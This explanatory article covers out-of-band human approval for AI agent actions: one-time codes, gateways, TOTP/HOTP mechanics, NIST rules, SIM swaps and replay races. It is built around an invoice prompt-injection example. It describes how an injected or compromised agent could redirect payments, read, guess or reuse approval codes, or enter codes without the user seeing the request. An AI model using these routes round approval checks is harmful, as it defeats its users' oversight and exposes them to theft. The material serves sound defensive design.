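# Out-of-band human approval for AI agent actions: one-time codes, phishing and spoofed requests

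## What is out-of-band approval for an AI agent, and why was it proposed?

Out-of-band approval is a safeguard for AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, a browser, a payment service or a command line. When an agent tries to do something consequential, software outside the agent, called the gateway, holds the action and sends a request to a person, called the approver, over a separate channel. If the agent runs on a laptop, for example, the request might appear as a notification on the user's phone. The action goes ahead only if the approver agrees. Approvers may answer by tapping a button, using a cryptographic key on their phone, or entering a one-time code, a short secret that expires soon and that the gateway accepts only once. Banks have confirmed transfers in much the same way for years.

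Developers brought out-of-band approval to AI agents for convenience and security. Agents often work while the user is away from the screen. *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a page by Auth0, which sells login and authorization services, recommends sending a request to the user's phone, partly because the agent can do other work while it waits for an answer. Security is a concern because agents read text written by strangers, and that text can change what they do.

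### From an instruction to a payment

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer connects it to tools and describes each tool to the model. The model can then write a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Software around the model runs the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text it uses to work out the next step. The cycle repeats until the task is finished.

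Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, compare an LLM agent to a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. An agent turns the user's wish into a plan, the plan into tool calls, and the tool calls into operations on a real system. A compiler is correct if its output behaves as the source code prescribes. Qu and colleagues argue that agents lack an adequate equivalent of this definition, which makes it hard to say what any given defense guarantees.

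A user might ask an agent to pay a 480-euro invoice from a known supplier, without knowing that someone has tampered with the invoice and that text inside it names a thief's account. If the agent copies that account number into its call to the payment tool, the money will go to the thief. The call will still look normal, because the amount and the supplier's name are correct and the account number is valid.

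The planted text is injected content, which is text in something the agent reads that steers the agent against its user's wishes. Researchers call the attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't need access to the conversation between user and agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker only needs to be able to place content in the agent's environment, such as in a web page, an email, a document or a database record.

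The attack works because everything the agent reads ends up in one context. An email containing an order to forward all files sits alongside the user's request to summarize the inbox. Qu and colleagues write that the agent "cannot reliably distinguish" the two, and they call this attribution confusion.

The invoice is a slightly different and arguably harder case, because the false account number need not take the form of a command. The user asked the agent to pay the invoice, and an invoice is where anyone would look for an account number, so a model that ignored every command in third-party text might still copy the wrong digits. The term "authority laundering", from *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), fits this case better. It means that a value that should count only as evidence gains the power to direct a privileged action. Under the rules Santos-Grueiro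 proposes, an agent may read and quote a document that an attacker could have altered, but text from that document cannot by itself fill in the recipient of an action. Checking that the tool call is well formed does not help, because a call with a thief's account number in it is still well formed.

### How often injected content still works

The best models of 2026 resist injected content far better than their predecessors. The 2026 survey cites two earlier benchmarks with attack success rates above 60%. Recent rates are much lower, though seldom zero.

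*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition that produced the largest set of attempts. Its 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. The scoring was strict, since an attack had to produce the harmful action and also meet conditions on concealing it. But participants could see the whole conversation, an advantage that the sender of a doctored invoice would not have.

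*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line tasks, with attacks planted in the files, settings and program output that the agents had to read. A run counted as compromised only if the planted text affected what the agent did or decided, not if the agent merely noticed or quoted it. On average 19.6% of attacks succeeded, from 3.2% for the most robust model to 41.9% for the least. This average is weak evidence about frontier models, because the 19 include GPT-3.5-Turbo and several small open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already replaced the newest ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when the paper appeared in October. It is better evidence about the older and cheaper models that developers can still choose to build on.

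The developers of the strongest models report the most encouraging results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,810 selected attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. For Anthropic's Opus 5, The Decoder reports 2.0% after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test, and no successful attacks on its browser agent in 129 scenarios. OpenAI also sent 16,600 attack emails to the simulated inboxes of its "dots", always-on personal agents that run on Astra. It recorded no successes, either with these emails or in a further 2,638 attempts in which an attacking model kept rewriting one email in response to the agent's behavior.

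These results weaken any case for human approval that rests on injection alone, but a cautious developer could still make that case. If the 129 browser scenarios count as independent trials, zero successful attacks is still compatible with a true attack success rate of about 2.3%. The 16,600 emails came in 100 batches from a single attacking system, so they amount to far fewer than 16,600 independent trials. OpenAI's human testers also found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and sought confirmation. The company changed its policies in response, and judged that the attacks still known to work took significant setup and were often hard to reproduce.

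Someone who sends doctored invoices to thousands of firms can succeed even if nearly all of them fail. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams on the web (Fortune, 2025).

### Why developers pause some actions

If a few attacks will get through, it matters how much harm they can do. A bad summary wastes some of the user's time, but a completed transfer, a deleted archive or a confidential message to an outsider may be impossible to undo. Developers therefore tend to require approval for actions like these and let the agent do the rest of its work without pausing. Typical cases in Auth0's documentation are the final purchase of a flight and hotel, access to a person's health records, and the release of a new software version to a live system.

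Pausing for approval also catches plain mistakes. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces full of ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. It counted unintended outcomes with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and get the user's approval. With the policy, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. OpenAI made these tests deliberately difficult, so the rates do not describe everyday use, but they suggest that asking first helps even when nobody is attacking.

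A confirmation policy of this kind is only text that the model reads. If the model overlooks it, or if injected content outweighs it, the model does not pause for confirmation. A gateway blocks the payment until it is approved, whatever the model writes.

Out-of-band approval can stop a compromised agent only if something other than the agent enforces the user's decision. In the flow that Auth0 describes, the agent sends a request to an authorization server, which notifies the user and passes the user's decision back to the agent. The agent then acts only if the answer is yes. Like other vendors, Auth0 says that even a compromised agent cannot carry out sensitive actions without explicit human approval, but an agent that has the user's bank password could skip the request. For the claim to be true, the payment service, or a gateway in front of it, has to reject every call that arrives without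 a valid approval.

### Identity, permission and channel

People tend to confuse authentication, which establishes who somebody is, with authorization, which determines whether a particular action may run. Logging in to a bank in the morning authenticates a user, but a transfer of 480 euros to a particular account that afternoon still needs authorization.

With a human customer, there is often little difference between verifying who logged in and verifying who approved a payment, because the same person does both. The difference is larger with an AI agent, which works inside the user's session or with the user's credentials. Every request it makes carries the user's identity, including a request to pay a thief. Checking the session again would only reconfirm that identity, and the bank would still not know whether the user had approved this payment.

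Auth0 builds its approvals on Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication and a companion standard, Rich Authorization Requests. The first name can be confusing because it says "Authentication", but Auth0 uses the standard here to authorize single actions.

For an approval to be sound, the gateway has to verify that the reply came from the right person and that it refers only to this action.

A factor is a kind of evidence about identity: something a person knows, such as a password, something they have, such as a phone, or something they are, such as a fingerprint. A channel is the path a message takes, such as a browser session, a text message or a push notification. Using more factors doesn't necessarily mean using more channels. For example, someone who types a password and then a code from their phone into the same web page has used two factors but sent both through one channel.

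Out-of-band approval is approval given over a separate channel from the one in which the action was requested. For an agent, whether a channel is separate depends on the agent's reach, which is everything it can read, write or operate. A code emailed to a person at a shop's checkout page is out-of-band for that person, but not for an agent that manages their inbox.

### Why a "yes" in the agent's chat is weak evidence

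The simplest form of approval uses the agent's own chat window instead of a second channel. The agent asks whether it should pay the invoice, and the user types "yes". The drop in unintended transactions under OpenAI's confirmation policy suggests that this helps, but the reply is poor evidence of consent when the model may already be acting on injected content.

One problem is that the model writes the question. If the question was "Shall I pay the 480 euros to your supplier?", the user agreed to that sentence without seeing the account number. The model also interprets the reply, including whether "yes, but check the date first" counts as permission. The reply enters the same context as the invoice and every other document the agent has opened, where a planted sentence claiming that the user has already agreed is text just like the real reply. Santos-Grueiro lists marking an approval as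 satisfied and skipping a confirmation among an attacker's likely goals. In that paper's design, the word "approved" copied from an untrusted source has no effect, because approval must come from a trusted record outside the model.

Some agents also take part in conversations that other people can join. OpenAI's dots follow up with users over text message, email and Slack as well as in ChatGPT. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark that plants injected content in the places an agent reads, found that injection through group chats worked against every model tested, while injection by email succeeded in 2.0% to 20.0% of cases, depending on the model. The group chat result suggests that the weakness lies at least partly in how the agent handles chat content, which a stronger model may not fix.

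### What the invoice payment can rely on

In the invoice case, the parts divide according to who can influence them.

| Part | Who can influence it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction to pay the supplier | The user | Yes |
| The gateway | Whoever operates it | Yes |
| The user's phone | The user | Yes |
| The invoice | The supplier, and anyone who tampers with it | No |
| The model's words, including its summary of the payment | Anyone whose text the model has read | No |

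A "trusted" part here is one that the design depends on to behave properly. It can still fail, and malicious software on the phone would defeat the scheme. The user's instruction is trusted only for what it says, and it names a supplier but not an account. If the user's own records contain the supplier's account number, they are trusted too, and the gateway can check the account in the payment request against them.

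The last row is strict about the model, even though the model gains nothing from the theft, because anything it writes after opening the invoice may be influenced by the invoice. Santos-Grueiro applies the same rule to summaries, stored memories and tool outputs, which all stay untrusted if untrusted text helped shape them.

### Two senses of spoofing the approver

People who worry that an attacker could "spoof the approver" may have either of two failures in mind, and the remedies differ.

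An attacker can fake the approver's answer, so that the gateway records an approval of the payment that the user never gave. This could happen if the system accepted chat text as approval, if the agent could read the code and enter it itself, or if an impostor persuaded the user to share the code. To prevent this, the system must authenticate the answer by making it depend on something that neither the agent nor the attacker can obtain or imitate.

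An attacker can also deceive the approver about the action. For example, the user receives a real request on their own phone for the agent to pay 480 euros to the usual supplier, and approves it. The money still goes to the wrong account because the request omitted the account or described it falsely. A longer code or a better-protected phone would not prevent this, since both establish only that the user answered. Santos-Grueiro's design does not solve the problem either, because it relies on the approval record being correct. The paper acknowledges that untrusted text can still influence people outside the boundary the design checks.

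## How would a one-time code hold back an agent's action until a person agrees?

A one-time code defends against a faked approval because the gateway releases the 480 euros only after it receives a secret that the agent should not have.

### The invoice payment, step by step

The order of events matters as much as the code does. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance from a nonprofit that works on software security, gives a sequence for transfers that people make themselves. Adapted to an agent, it could run as follows:

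1. The agent calls the payment tool with the amount, the supplier's name and an account number.
2. The gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the bank and finds that its policy requires approval for payments.
3. The gateway saves the call as a pending request and returns a notice to the agent that the request is waiting.
4. The gateway generates a random code, stores it with the request and an expiry time, and sends it to the user's phone with a description of the payment.
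5. The user reads the description and, if they agree, types the code into a page that the gateway runs.
6. The gateway checks that the code is correct, current and unused, and marks it as used in the same operation.
7. The gateway sends the saved payment to the bank and returns the result to the agent.

If the user ignores the message, the code expires and the money stays where it is.

At step 2, the gateway should treat everything in the call as untrusted data. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls against formal rules, does this and looks up the facts it needs in the company's own records.

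The notice at step 3 should also reveal as little as possible. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes a gateway that follows much the same steps but uses a passkey (a cryptographic login key on the user's phone) instead of a code. While a call is on hold, the agent receives only a reference number. According to its documentation, TrueFoundry's commercial agent gateway returns a held call as a successful result, with a separate field that marks the approval as pending, so software that doesn't recognise this convention might treat the supplier as paid.

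OWASP also recommends a final check tied to execution, in case an attacker skips an earlier step. In the invoice case, the part of the gateway that connects to the bank would check for a valid approval, even though another part should already have verified one.

### Codes the gateway sends and codes a device computes

In the steps above, the gateway generates the code and sends it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls such a code an out-of-band secret and sets rules for it in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). NIST wrote these rules for people proving their identity to online services, so they apply to an agent gateway only by analogy.

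The alternative is an authenticator app or a small hardware token that computes codes from a key it shares with the gateway. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* uses "one-time passcode" only for codes computed this way, although most people use the term for both kinds.

A computed code needs no delivery, so it works without a phone signal and nobody can intercept it on the way to the phone. But the gateway has to keep a copy of every user's key, and anyone who steals a key can compute that user's codes. The gateway can store a random code with one particular payment, whereas a computed code depends only on the key and on a counter or clock. The app would therefore show the same digits for a payment to the supplier and a payment to the thief.

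### How the digits come about

M'Raihi, Bellare and colleagues (2005), in *HOTP*, published the counter-based method:

HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))

K is the secret key, and C is a counter that goes up by one with each code. HMAC-SHA-1 combines them into a 160-bit string. Someone who has collected many earlier codes but lacks the key can only guess the next one.

A 160-bit value is too long to type comfortably, so the Truncate step shortens it to six digits. It reads the last four bits as a position between 0 and 15, takes the four bytes that start there, drops the first bit, and keeps the last six digits of the resulting number. In M'Raihi and colleagues' example, the position is 10, the four bytes there make the number 1,357,872,921, and the code is 872921.

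A counter can get out of step, for instance when a user generates a code and never enters it. The server therefore also tries the next few counter values. M'Raihi, Machani and colleagues (2011), in *TOTP*, replaced the counter with the time:

TOTP = HOTP(K, T), where T = (current time − T0) / X, rounded down

The current time is the number of seconds since the start of 1970, T0 is normally 0, and the time step X is normally 30 seconds. At 59 seconds, T is 59/30 rounded down, which is 1. One second later, T becomes 2 and the code changes. The test values in the 2011 document include two moments in March 2005, two seconds apart, at 1,111,111,109 and 1,111,111,111 seconds. A new step begins between them, so the eight-digit code changes from 07081804 to 14050471.

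People type slowly and networks add delay, so a code read near the end of one time step often arrives during the next. M'Raihi and colleagues recommend allowing at most one extra time step for this delay. A code can then work for almost a minute if the user reads it as soon as it appears.

### How long a code should last

NIST allows much longer for codes that the gateway sends, with up to 10 minutes for the whole exchange. Commercial defaults can be stricter. In a Ping Identity transaction service, a pending transaction expires after 180 seconds by default and then has to start again.

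A code that expires quickly gives a thief less time to use it, but it suits agents badly because the user is often away when the agent asks for approval. A user who comes back from lunch to an expired code has to get the agent to start over. To avoid this, the request and the code can have separate lifetimes. NIST's rules let a service alert the phone first and send the secret only after the phone has connected. A gateway could likewise hold the invoice payment all afternoon and generate the code when the user opens the request. The request would still need to expire eventually, because the user may have paid the invoice some other way by evening.

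### The odds of guessing a code

NIST requires at least six random digits and allows at most 100 consecutive failed attempts before the service disables that method of authentication for the account. Six digits make 1,000,000 possible codes, so someone who tries 100 different ones has a chance of 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000. The 2005 document gives a general formula:

chance of success = s × v / 10^d

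Here v is the number of attempts, d the number of digits, and s the number of codes the server would accept at that moment. A gateway that accepts the current time-based code and the two before it has s = 3, which raises the chance to 3 in 10,000. Adding two digits would cut the chance by a factor of 100.

These odds hold only if the attacker can't start over, so NIST specifies that sending a new code must not reset the count of failures. Without that rule, a compromised agent could request a payment, make 100 guesses and repeat. Its chance of at least one hit would be about 9.5% after 1,000 rounds and slightly over half after 7,000. Software can get through that many rounds quickly. M'Raihi and colleagues also require the limit to apply across sessions, so an attacker can't get extra guesses by opening many at once.

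Even NIST's limit may be too high for an agent that often needs approval, because it applies to consecutive failures and a successful login clears the count. Suppose a user approves ten actions a day and a compromised agent submits 99 wrong guesses before each approval. That makes 990 guesses a day without reaching 100 in a row, and over a year the chance of at least one correct guess is about 30%. This is a worst case, since a good gateway would raise an alarm at 990 wrong codes a day. NIST lets organizations set lower limits, and OWASP advises restarting the whole authorization after a set number of failures. If the gateway cancelled each request after five wrong codes, the chance of a correct guess would be 1 in 200,000 per request.

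Strict limits have a drawback too, because an agent that can submit guesses can deliberately use up the allowance and lock the user out. The lockout blocks the payment to the thief along with every other action that needs a code. It would be better if the agent couldn't submit codes at all, which depends on where the user types them.

### Making sure a code works only once

A time-based code remains mathematically correct for its whole time step, so it is single-use only if the gateway keeps track of the codes it has accepted and refuses them afterward. Both NIST and the TOTP document require this. The rule prevents replay, in which someone records a valid code and submits it again. Without it, an agent that had seen the code for the invoice could pay the supplier twice.

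Established security products have allowed one-time codes to be reused. In August 2025 the software company HashiCorp published two bulletins about Vault, its product for guarding passwords and keys. *Vault TOTP Secrets Engine Code Reuse* (2025) reported that Vault's code checker could accept a used code again before it expired. *Vault Login MFA Bypass of Rate Limiting and TOTP Token Reuse* (2025) reported the same weakness in Vault's login system, along with a way around the limit on attempts. HashiCorp has fixed these flaws.

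A gateway that records used codes can still accept one twice if it checks that a code is unused but marks it as used a moment later. When two copies of the same submission arrive almost together, the gateway can check both before it marks the code. Both checks then pass, the payment goes through twice, and the supplier receives 960 euros.

Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. GCVE's *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists more than 1,400 vulnerabilities of this type. One, from July 2026, affected a login package that looked up an authorization code and deleted it in separate steps, so two simultaneous requests could both redeem the same code.

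The remedy is to check and consume the code in a single indivisible operation. The gateway has its database mark the code as used only if it is still unused, and report whether anything changed. The database handles competing instructions one at a time, so the second changes nothing and the gateway refuses that attempt to use the code. Kodathala and colleagues use this kind of indivisible step for approvals.

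*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested single-use tokens for agents' tool calls, and the checker refused all 452 immediate attempts to reuse a token. The test ran in one process, so it provides little evidence of how well a gateway spread over several servers would block reuse, because those servers would need one shared record of used codes.

If the gateway pays first and marks the code as used afterward, a crash in between leaves a completed payment and a code that still works. Marking the code first is safer, though a crash may then leave a used code and no payment. In that case, the user may have to approve the invoice again once the bank confirms that no money moved, but this is less trouble than recovering a duplicate payment. *LEANGUARD* likewise records a reservation before the tool runs, so that nobody can repeat a single-use operation while its outcome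 is unknown.

The record of used approvals also has to be stored where restarting the agent won't affect it. Kodathala and colleagues tested the approval features of common agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. In five cases, an approval worked a second time after the testers rolled the agent back to an earlier saved state and resumed it. The frameworks stored the approval as part of that state, with no expiry or unique number, so restoring the state made the approval usable again.

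### Single use does not decide what the code pays for

Suppose the user opens an authenticator app and gives the agent the current code to approve the 480-euro payment to the supplier. A compromised agent can submit that code with a transfer to the thief instead. The gateway computes the code expected at that moment, confirms that the submitted code matches and has not been used, and sends the money to the thief, because neither check covers the payment details.

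In scripted trials with simulated approvers, Kodathala and colleagues found that a one-time code never stopped a compromised agent from changing the details of an action after approval. They also modeled the protocol in Tamarin, a program that either proves a security property or finds an attack that breaks it. For a code relayed through the agent's chat, Tamarin proved that each approval runs at most one action, but it also found an attack in which the person never approved that action.

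A code generated for one request can give more protection if the gateway refuses it for every other request. Under a separate OWASP checklist item, *Out of band authentication requests are usable once*, codes should be valid once "and only for the original authentication request". This is part of action binding, which ties an approval to one exact action, but the details of the request must also stay fixed while the user decides.

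### Typing the code into the chat or into the gateway's page

In the most familiar setup, a code arrives on the user's phone and they type it into the session where they started. When someone logs in to a bank, that session is their own browser window. The obvious equivalent when working with an agent is the chat, and a message from the agent saying "I've sent you a code, please enter it here" would look normal.

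A code typed into the chat passes through the agent on its way to the gateway, so the agent can decide when to submit it and with which request. The gateway can check that the code is correct, but not whether the agent passed it on faithfully. Under Kodathala and colleagues' test, such a code is no longer an independent factor, because a compromised agent can supply it.

If the user types the code into the gateway's own page, the code goes straight to the gateway and the agent learns only the outcome. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, similarly lets a tool that needs information from the user either have the agent's application display a form or send the user to a web page. As Kodathala and colleagues note, the specification directs sensitive exchanges to the web page, which keeps them away from the agent's application. This gives little protection if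 the user opens the page in a browser that the agent is operating.

NIST also accepts codes sent in the opposite direction. The code appears in the session on the laptop, and the user types it into an app on the phone, which sends it to the service. This may suit agents better because the gateway would accept the code only from the registered phone, so a compromised agent that read it on the laptop couldn't use it. The user would still have to read the description on the phone before typing the code, since the agent could display the code for a different payment from the one it was asked to make.

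## Can the code be intercepted, or read by the agent itself?

A one-time code is evidence of the user's consent only if nobody else could have supplied it. Criminals have several ways to steal the codes that banks and websites send to customers, and most of these methods could also expose the code for the 480-euro invoice. An agent that already reads the user's email or text messages may be able to see the code without stealing it.

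### How criminals get codes in ordinary logins

Phone carriers link each number to a SIM card, the chip that identifies a customer to the network. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades the carrier to link the victim's number to a different card. In a port-out, they move the number to an account with another carrier. Either way, the victim's phone loses service and the criminal's phone receives the calls and texts, including any codes. *An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) reports that a SIM swap typically takes no more than two hours and often works immediately, while a port-out can take several days.

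Other attackers intercept messages inside the network without taking over the victim's phone number. Lee and colleagues point to research on weaknesses in older radio protocols and in the signalling that carriers use to route calls and texts. Victims are less likely to notice this because their phones may keep working normally.

Malware on a phone can read a code after it arrives. According to VUSec, a security research group in Amsterdam, the makers of banking malware for PCs responded to texted codes by adding phone apps that could intercept them. If the user's texts also appear on a laptop or tablet, an attacker may not need to infect the phone, because anyone who controls that other device can read the texts there. Some users also give their codes directly to impostors.

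### A test of US carriers in 2019

Lee and colleagues at Princeton tested how well carriers protected their customers' numbers. They opened 50 prepaid accounts, ten each with AT&T, T-Mobile, Tracfone, US Mobile and Verizon, and made calls and sent texts from each for at least a week. Research assistants then phoned customer service and asked to move each number to a new SIM card. The assistants followed a script and played an attacker who knew only the customer's name and number.

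The carriers made the change in 39 of the 50 cases. AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon granted all 30 requests. Tracfone granted six and US Mobile three. In those nine cases, the representative never authenticated the caller. The software evidently let staff change an account without completing a check. A confirmation policy that exists only in an agent's instructions has the same weakness.

These figures are old, and the success rate today may be quite different. T-Mobile told the researchers in January 2020 that it had dropped one of its weak checks. In November 2023 the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, adopted rules that require carriers to authenticate customers more securely. Lee and colleagues report that the rules cite their work more than 50 times. The 50 accounts were also all prepaid. The team tried only three postpaid accounts, which seemed to have stronger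 checks, but three are too few to show much.

The same study found that 17 of 145 websites offering codes by phone allowed settings under which a criminal could take over an account with a SIM swap alone. These sites used the phone number both to reset a forgotten password and to confirm the login, so a criminal with the stolen number could pass both checks. An agent gateway could have a similar weakness if it let users replace a lost approval device using only a texted code.

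### How much SIM swapping people report

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 971 complaints about SIM swaps to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with losses of $17,366,758. The average loss was about $17,900 per complaint, but SIM swaps made up fewer than one in a thousand of the year's complaints.

Account takeovers cost far more, with losses of $359.7 million across about 4,700 complaints. The FBI's advice on them is about criminals who pose as bank support staff, which suggests that deceiving customers is more lucrative than deceiving carriers. The comparison is rough because many victims never complain, and those who do may not know how the thief got in.

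SIM swapping is also an awkward way to attack an agent's approvals. In an ordinary login, a thief who has the victim's password can request a code at any time. To steal the invoice money, the thief would need the agent to request the wrong payment, control of the user's number when the gateway sent the code, and a way to submit the code. Taking over thousands of phone numbers also takes far more effort than sending doctored invoices to thousands of firms, so a thief who tried it would probably choose a user whose agent handles large sums.

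A stolen code is also less useful to a thief if the gateway accepts it for only one request. It could release only the payment waiting for it, whereas a stolen login code can open a whole account. The theft still does harm if the thief set up that payment.

### Why NIST restricts texts and forbids email

NIST requires an out-of-band device to prove which device it is. An app can do this with a cryptographic key that the service registers when the user enrolls the phone. With a texted code, the SIM card identifies the device, so the service depends on the carrier to keep the number linked to the right person. NIST also requires encryption on the second channel, except on the phone network.

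In a 2016 draft, NIST declared texted codes deprecated, meaning that services should move away from them. Lee and colleagues recount that it softened this a year later and called them "restricted". In the 2025 guidelines, codes sent by text or voice call are still the only restricted method. NIST keeps them because some public services still need them. An organization that uses them has to accept that the risk will probably grow, and it takes on four duties:

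- It must offer users at least one unrestricted alternative.
- It must tell them about the risks and the alternatives.
- It must cover the extra risks in its own risk assessment.
- It must plan how to move users to another method if NIST withdraws its permission.

So a gateway operator that followed these rules would have to support another method even if it chose texts for their low cost. NIST also advises services to look for warning signs, such as a recent SIM change or number transfer, before they send a code. These checks could help a gateway spot suspicious requests, such as a payment request that comes an hour after a SIM change.

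NIST does not allow email for out-of-band authentication because a password may be all that protects the inbox, someone could intercept the message in transit or on a mail server, and an attacker could reroute the mail, for instance by falsifying the internet's address records.

Lee and colleagues, however, recommended emailed codes as a secure way for carriers to check callers. That advice was sound against the attacker in their study, who knew a name and a phone number but had no access to the customer's mail. It would be wrong for an agent that manages the user's inbox. The user has already given the agent access, so it can read the code without any of NIST's three problems occurring.

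NIST's ban still allows services to email recovery codes to people who have lost their usual way of logging in. Suppose a gateway requires a passkey for every payment but emails a recovery code when someone reports a lost phone. An agent that reads the inbox could see that code, and an attacker who controlled the agent might be able to use it to register a new phone. NIST warns against letting someone use one factor to obtain another. Lee and colleagues found ten websites that recommended a secure method but also suggested an insecure one as a backup.

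### When two devices share a channel

Texted codes protected bank customers from malware on their PCs because the codes arrived on a device the malware did not control. In *How Anywhere Computing Just Killed Your Phone-Based Two-Factor Authentication* (2016), Konoth and van der Veen argued that this protection was being removed by synchronization, which companies had added so that customers could switch easily between phone and computer. They demonstrated attacks on Android and iOS in which someone who controlled the browser on a PC could obtain the codes sent to the phone. Those attacks are a decade old and may no longer work, but the reasoning applies to any link that carries codes from one device to another.

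In that research, the attacker first had to break into the PC. A user who installs a desktop agent may deliberately give it much the same access. If the laptop shows the user's texts, the agent can read the code for the invoice on the screen. The agent may also find the code in a phone notification copied to the laptop, or in a clipboard that the two devices share. NIST suggests copy and paste to spare people from typing codes on small screens. That is sensible advice, but an agent that can read the clipboard could read the code too.

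NIST allows two channels to end on the same device, provided that the device "does not leak information from one ..." without the user's participation. A single phone can meet this condition. Phones normally keep apps apart, so an agent in one app cannot read what the gateway shows in another unless the user has allowed it to read notifications or control the screen. A phone and a laptop can fail to meet it if the laptop displays the phone's messages.

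A person who reads a code on their phone and types it into a laptop also moves information between channels, but doing so shows that they are taking part. NIST accepts typing a one-time code as a sign of "authentication intent", meaning that the person has explicitly responded to this particular request. The aim is to make it harder for malware to use someone's credentials without their knowledge. If an agent can find the code and type it in, a typed code no longer shows that the user took part.

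An agent could enter the code itself without any attacker instructing it to. If a user tells it to pay an invoice, and a page asks for a code that has just arrived in the inbox, entering the code may look like the next step in the task. The gateway would then record an approval even though the user hadn't seen the request, and nobody would have checked whether the account number on the invoice had been altered.

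### What the agent can read, forge or answer

Kodathala and colleagues define independence by the agent's reach. They assume the worst case, in which an attacker controls everything within that reach, including the computer the agent runs on and any credentials stored there. An approval is not independent if this attacker can do any of the following:

- **Read it.** The attacker can see a valid response or reconstruct one. This is the case if the gateway emails the code for the invoice to an inbox that the agent manages.
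- **Forge it.** The attacker can compute a valid response without the user. An authenticator app gives no protection if its secret key is also in a file or password manager that the agent can open, because the agent can then generate the codes itself.
- **Answer it.** The attacker can write to the channel that carries the response. If the user approves payments by replying "yes" to an email, an agent that can send mail from the user's account can approve them too.

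Kodathala and colleagues' full definition also covers weaknesses in what the user sees and in how an attacker could reuse or redirect an approval. An approval counts as an independent factor if, even against this attacker, the chance that an action runs without an honest user's approval is negligible. Otherwise they call it single-factor with respect to the agent, whatever the user had to type or carry. By this standard, even a passkey is not independent if it is on the agent's computer.

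A one-time code protects better when compromising the agent doesn't also expose the code. Suppose, for illustration, that injected content redirects one invoice payment in 100, and a thief can obtain the code in one case in 1,000. If the two events are independent, both happen in one case in 100,000. If the agent can read the code, whatever compromises the agent also exposes the code, and the thief may succeed in as many as one case in 100. The code would then add almost no protection against injected content, even though the user received it on a separate device.

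A code that appears on the laptop, where the agent can see it, can still meet this strict definition if the gateway accepts it only from the user's registered phone.

A gateway's operator cannot settle the question once for all users. A texted code might be independent of an agent that only searches the web, but useless as a check on one that operates a desktop where the user's messages appear. The answer can also change if the user connects their inbox to the agent after setting up the gateway, because the agent could then reach emailed approvals. The gateway may have no way of knowing about the change, so it would make sense to review the approval channel whenever the user gives the agent a new tool or account.

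### Replies from someone who seems to be the user

Outsiders can try to answer for the user too. Many workplaces give approvals by chat or email, and a gateway could accept "approved" from any account with the right name. In *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week study in which twenty researchers probed live agents, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) found that agents accepted confirmation from an identity they could not verify. The paper contrasts presented identity, such as a name on a chat account, with identity that rests on cryptography or multi-factor authentication.

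The agents in that study had to judge who was writing to them. A gateway can avoid such judgments by accepting only a response that depends on the user's registered phone or on a secret the agent can't reach, rather than text that an agent or a stranger could have written. A false claim of approval in the invoice might then sway the agent, but it would not release any money.

### Restoring the separation, and what it costs

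The most direct remedy is to limit what the agent can access. A user could keep approval messages in a mailbox that the agent cannot open, or run the agent on a separate machine. Shapira and colleagues put each of their agents on an isolated virtual machine, where the user could choose which services to connect. On a personal computer, the open-source agent software they used would by default have had access to all local files, credentials and services. Restricting access makes the agent less convenient, because it cannot answer messages it cannot read. Hiding only the messages that contain codes would be more convenient, but a filter could miss one.

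Users can also break the link between phone and computer. VUSec suggested using different Google accounts on the two devices, or receiving codes on a basic phone without apps. With separate accounts, users give up much of the synchronization they bought the devices for, and VUSec complained that this convenience had become more important than security. A basic phone means carrying a second handset, and it doesn't prevent SIM swaps or interception in the network because the codes still arrive by text.

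An authenticator app or hardware token doesn't use the phone network, so a criminal who steals the user's phone number can't use it to get the codes. The agent must not be able to read the secret key, but NIST allows people to copy keys to a synchronization service that meets its requirements. If the user's laptop receives a copy, the agent may be able to read it. Keeping the key on one device avoids this, but a user who loses that device also loses the key.

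Approval inside the gateway's own app on the phone gives stronger separation. The app can hold a key in the phone's hardware that other software cannot copy, and require a fingerprint or PIN for each approval, so the agent has no code to read or key to steal. NIST also recommends hardware that requires a physical action as a defense against malicious software on a device. But the user needs a suitable phone, charged and within reach, and the operator needs an alternative for people without one. Malware that takes over the phone could still defeat the scheme. In Kodathala and colleagues' tests, a second device added no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation on the agent's computer.

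All of these remedies fail if the agent can replace the approval device. To repair the link between browser and phone, VUSec proposed having users confirm the installation of a new app on the phone itself. Similarly, a gateway could require approval on the old phone before accepting a new one. If the old phone is lost, the gateway could accept recovery codes that the user printed at the start and kept on paper. Someone who has lost both may have to prove their identity in person or wait several days, which would delay the 480-euro payment to the supplier.

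### Which failures carry over to agents

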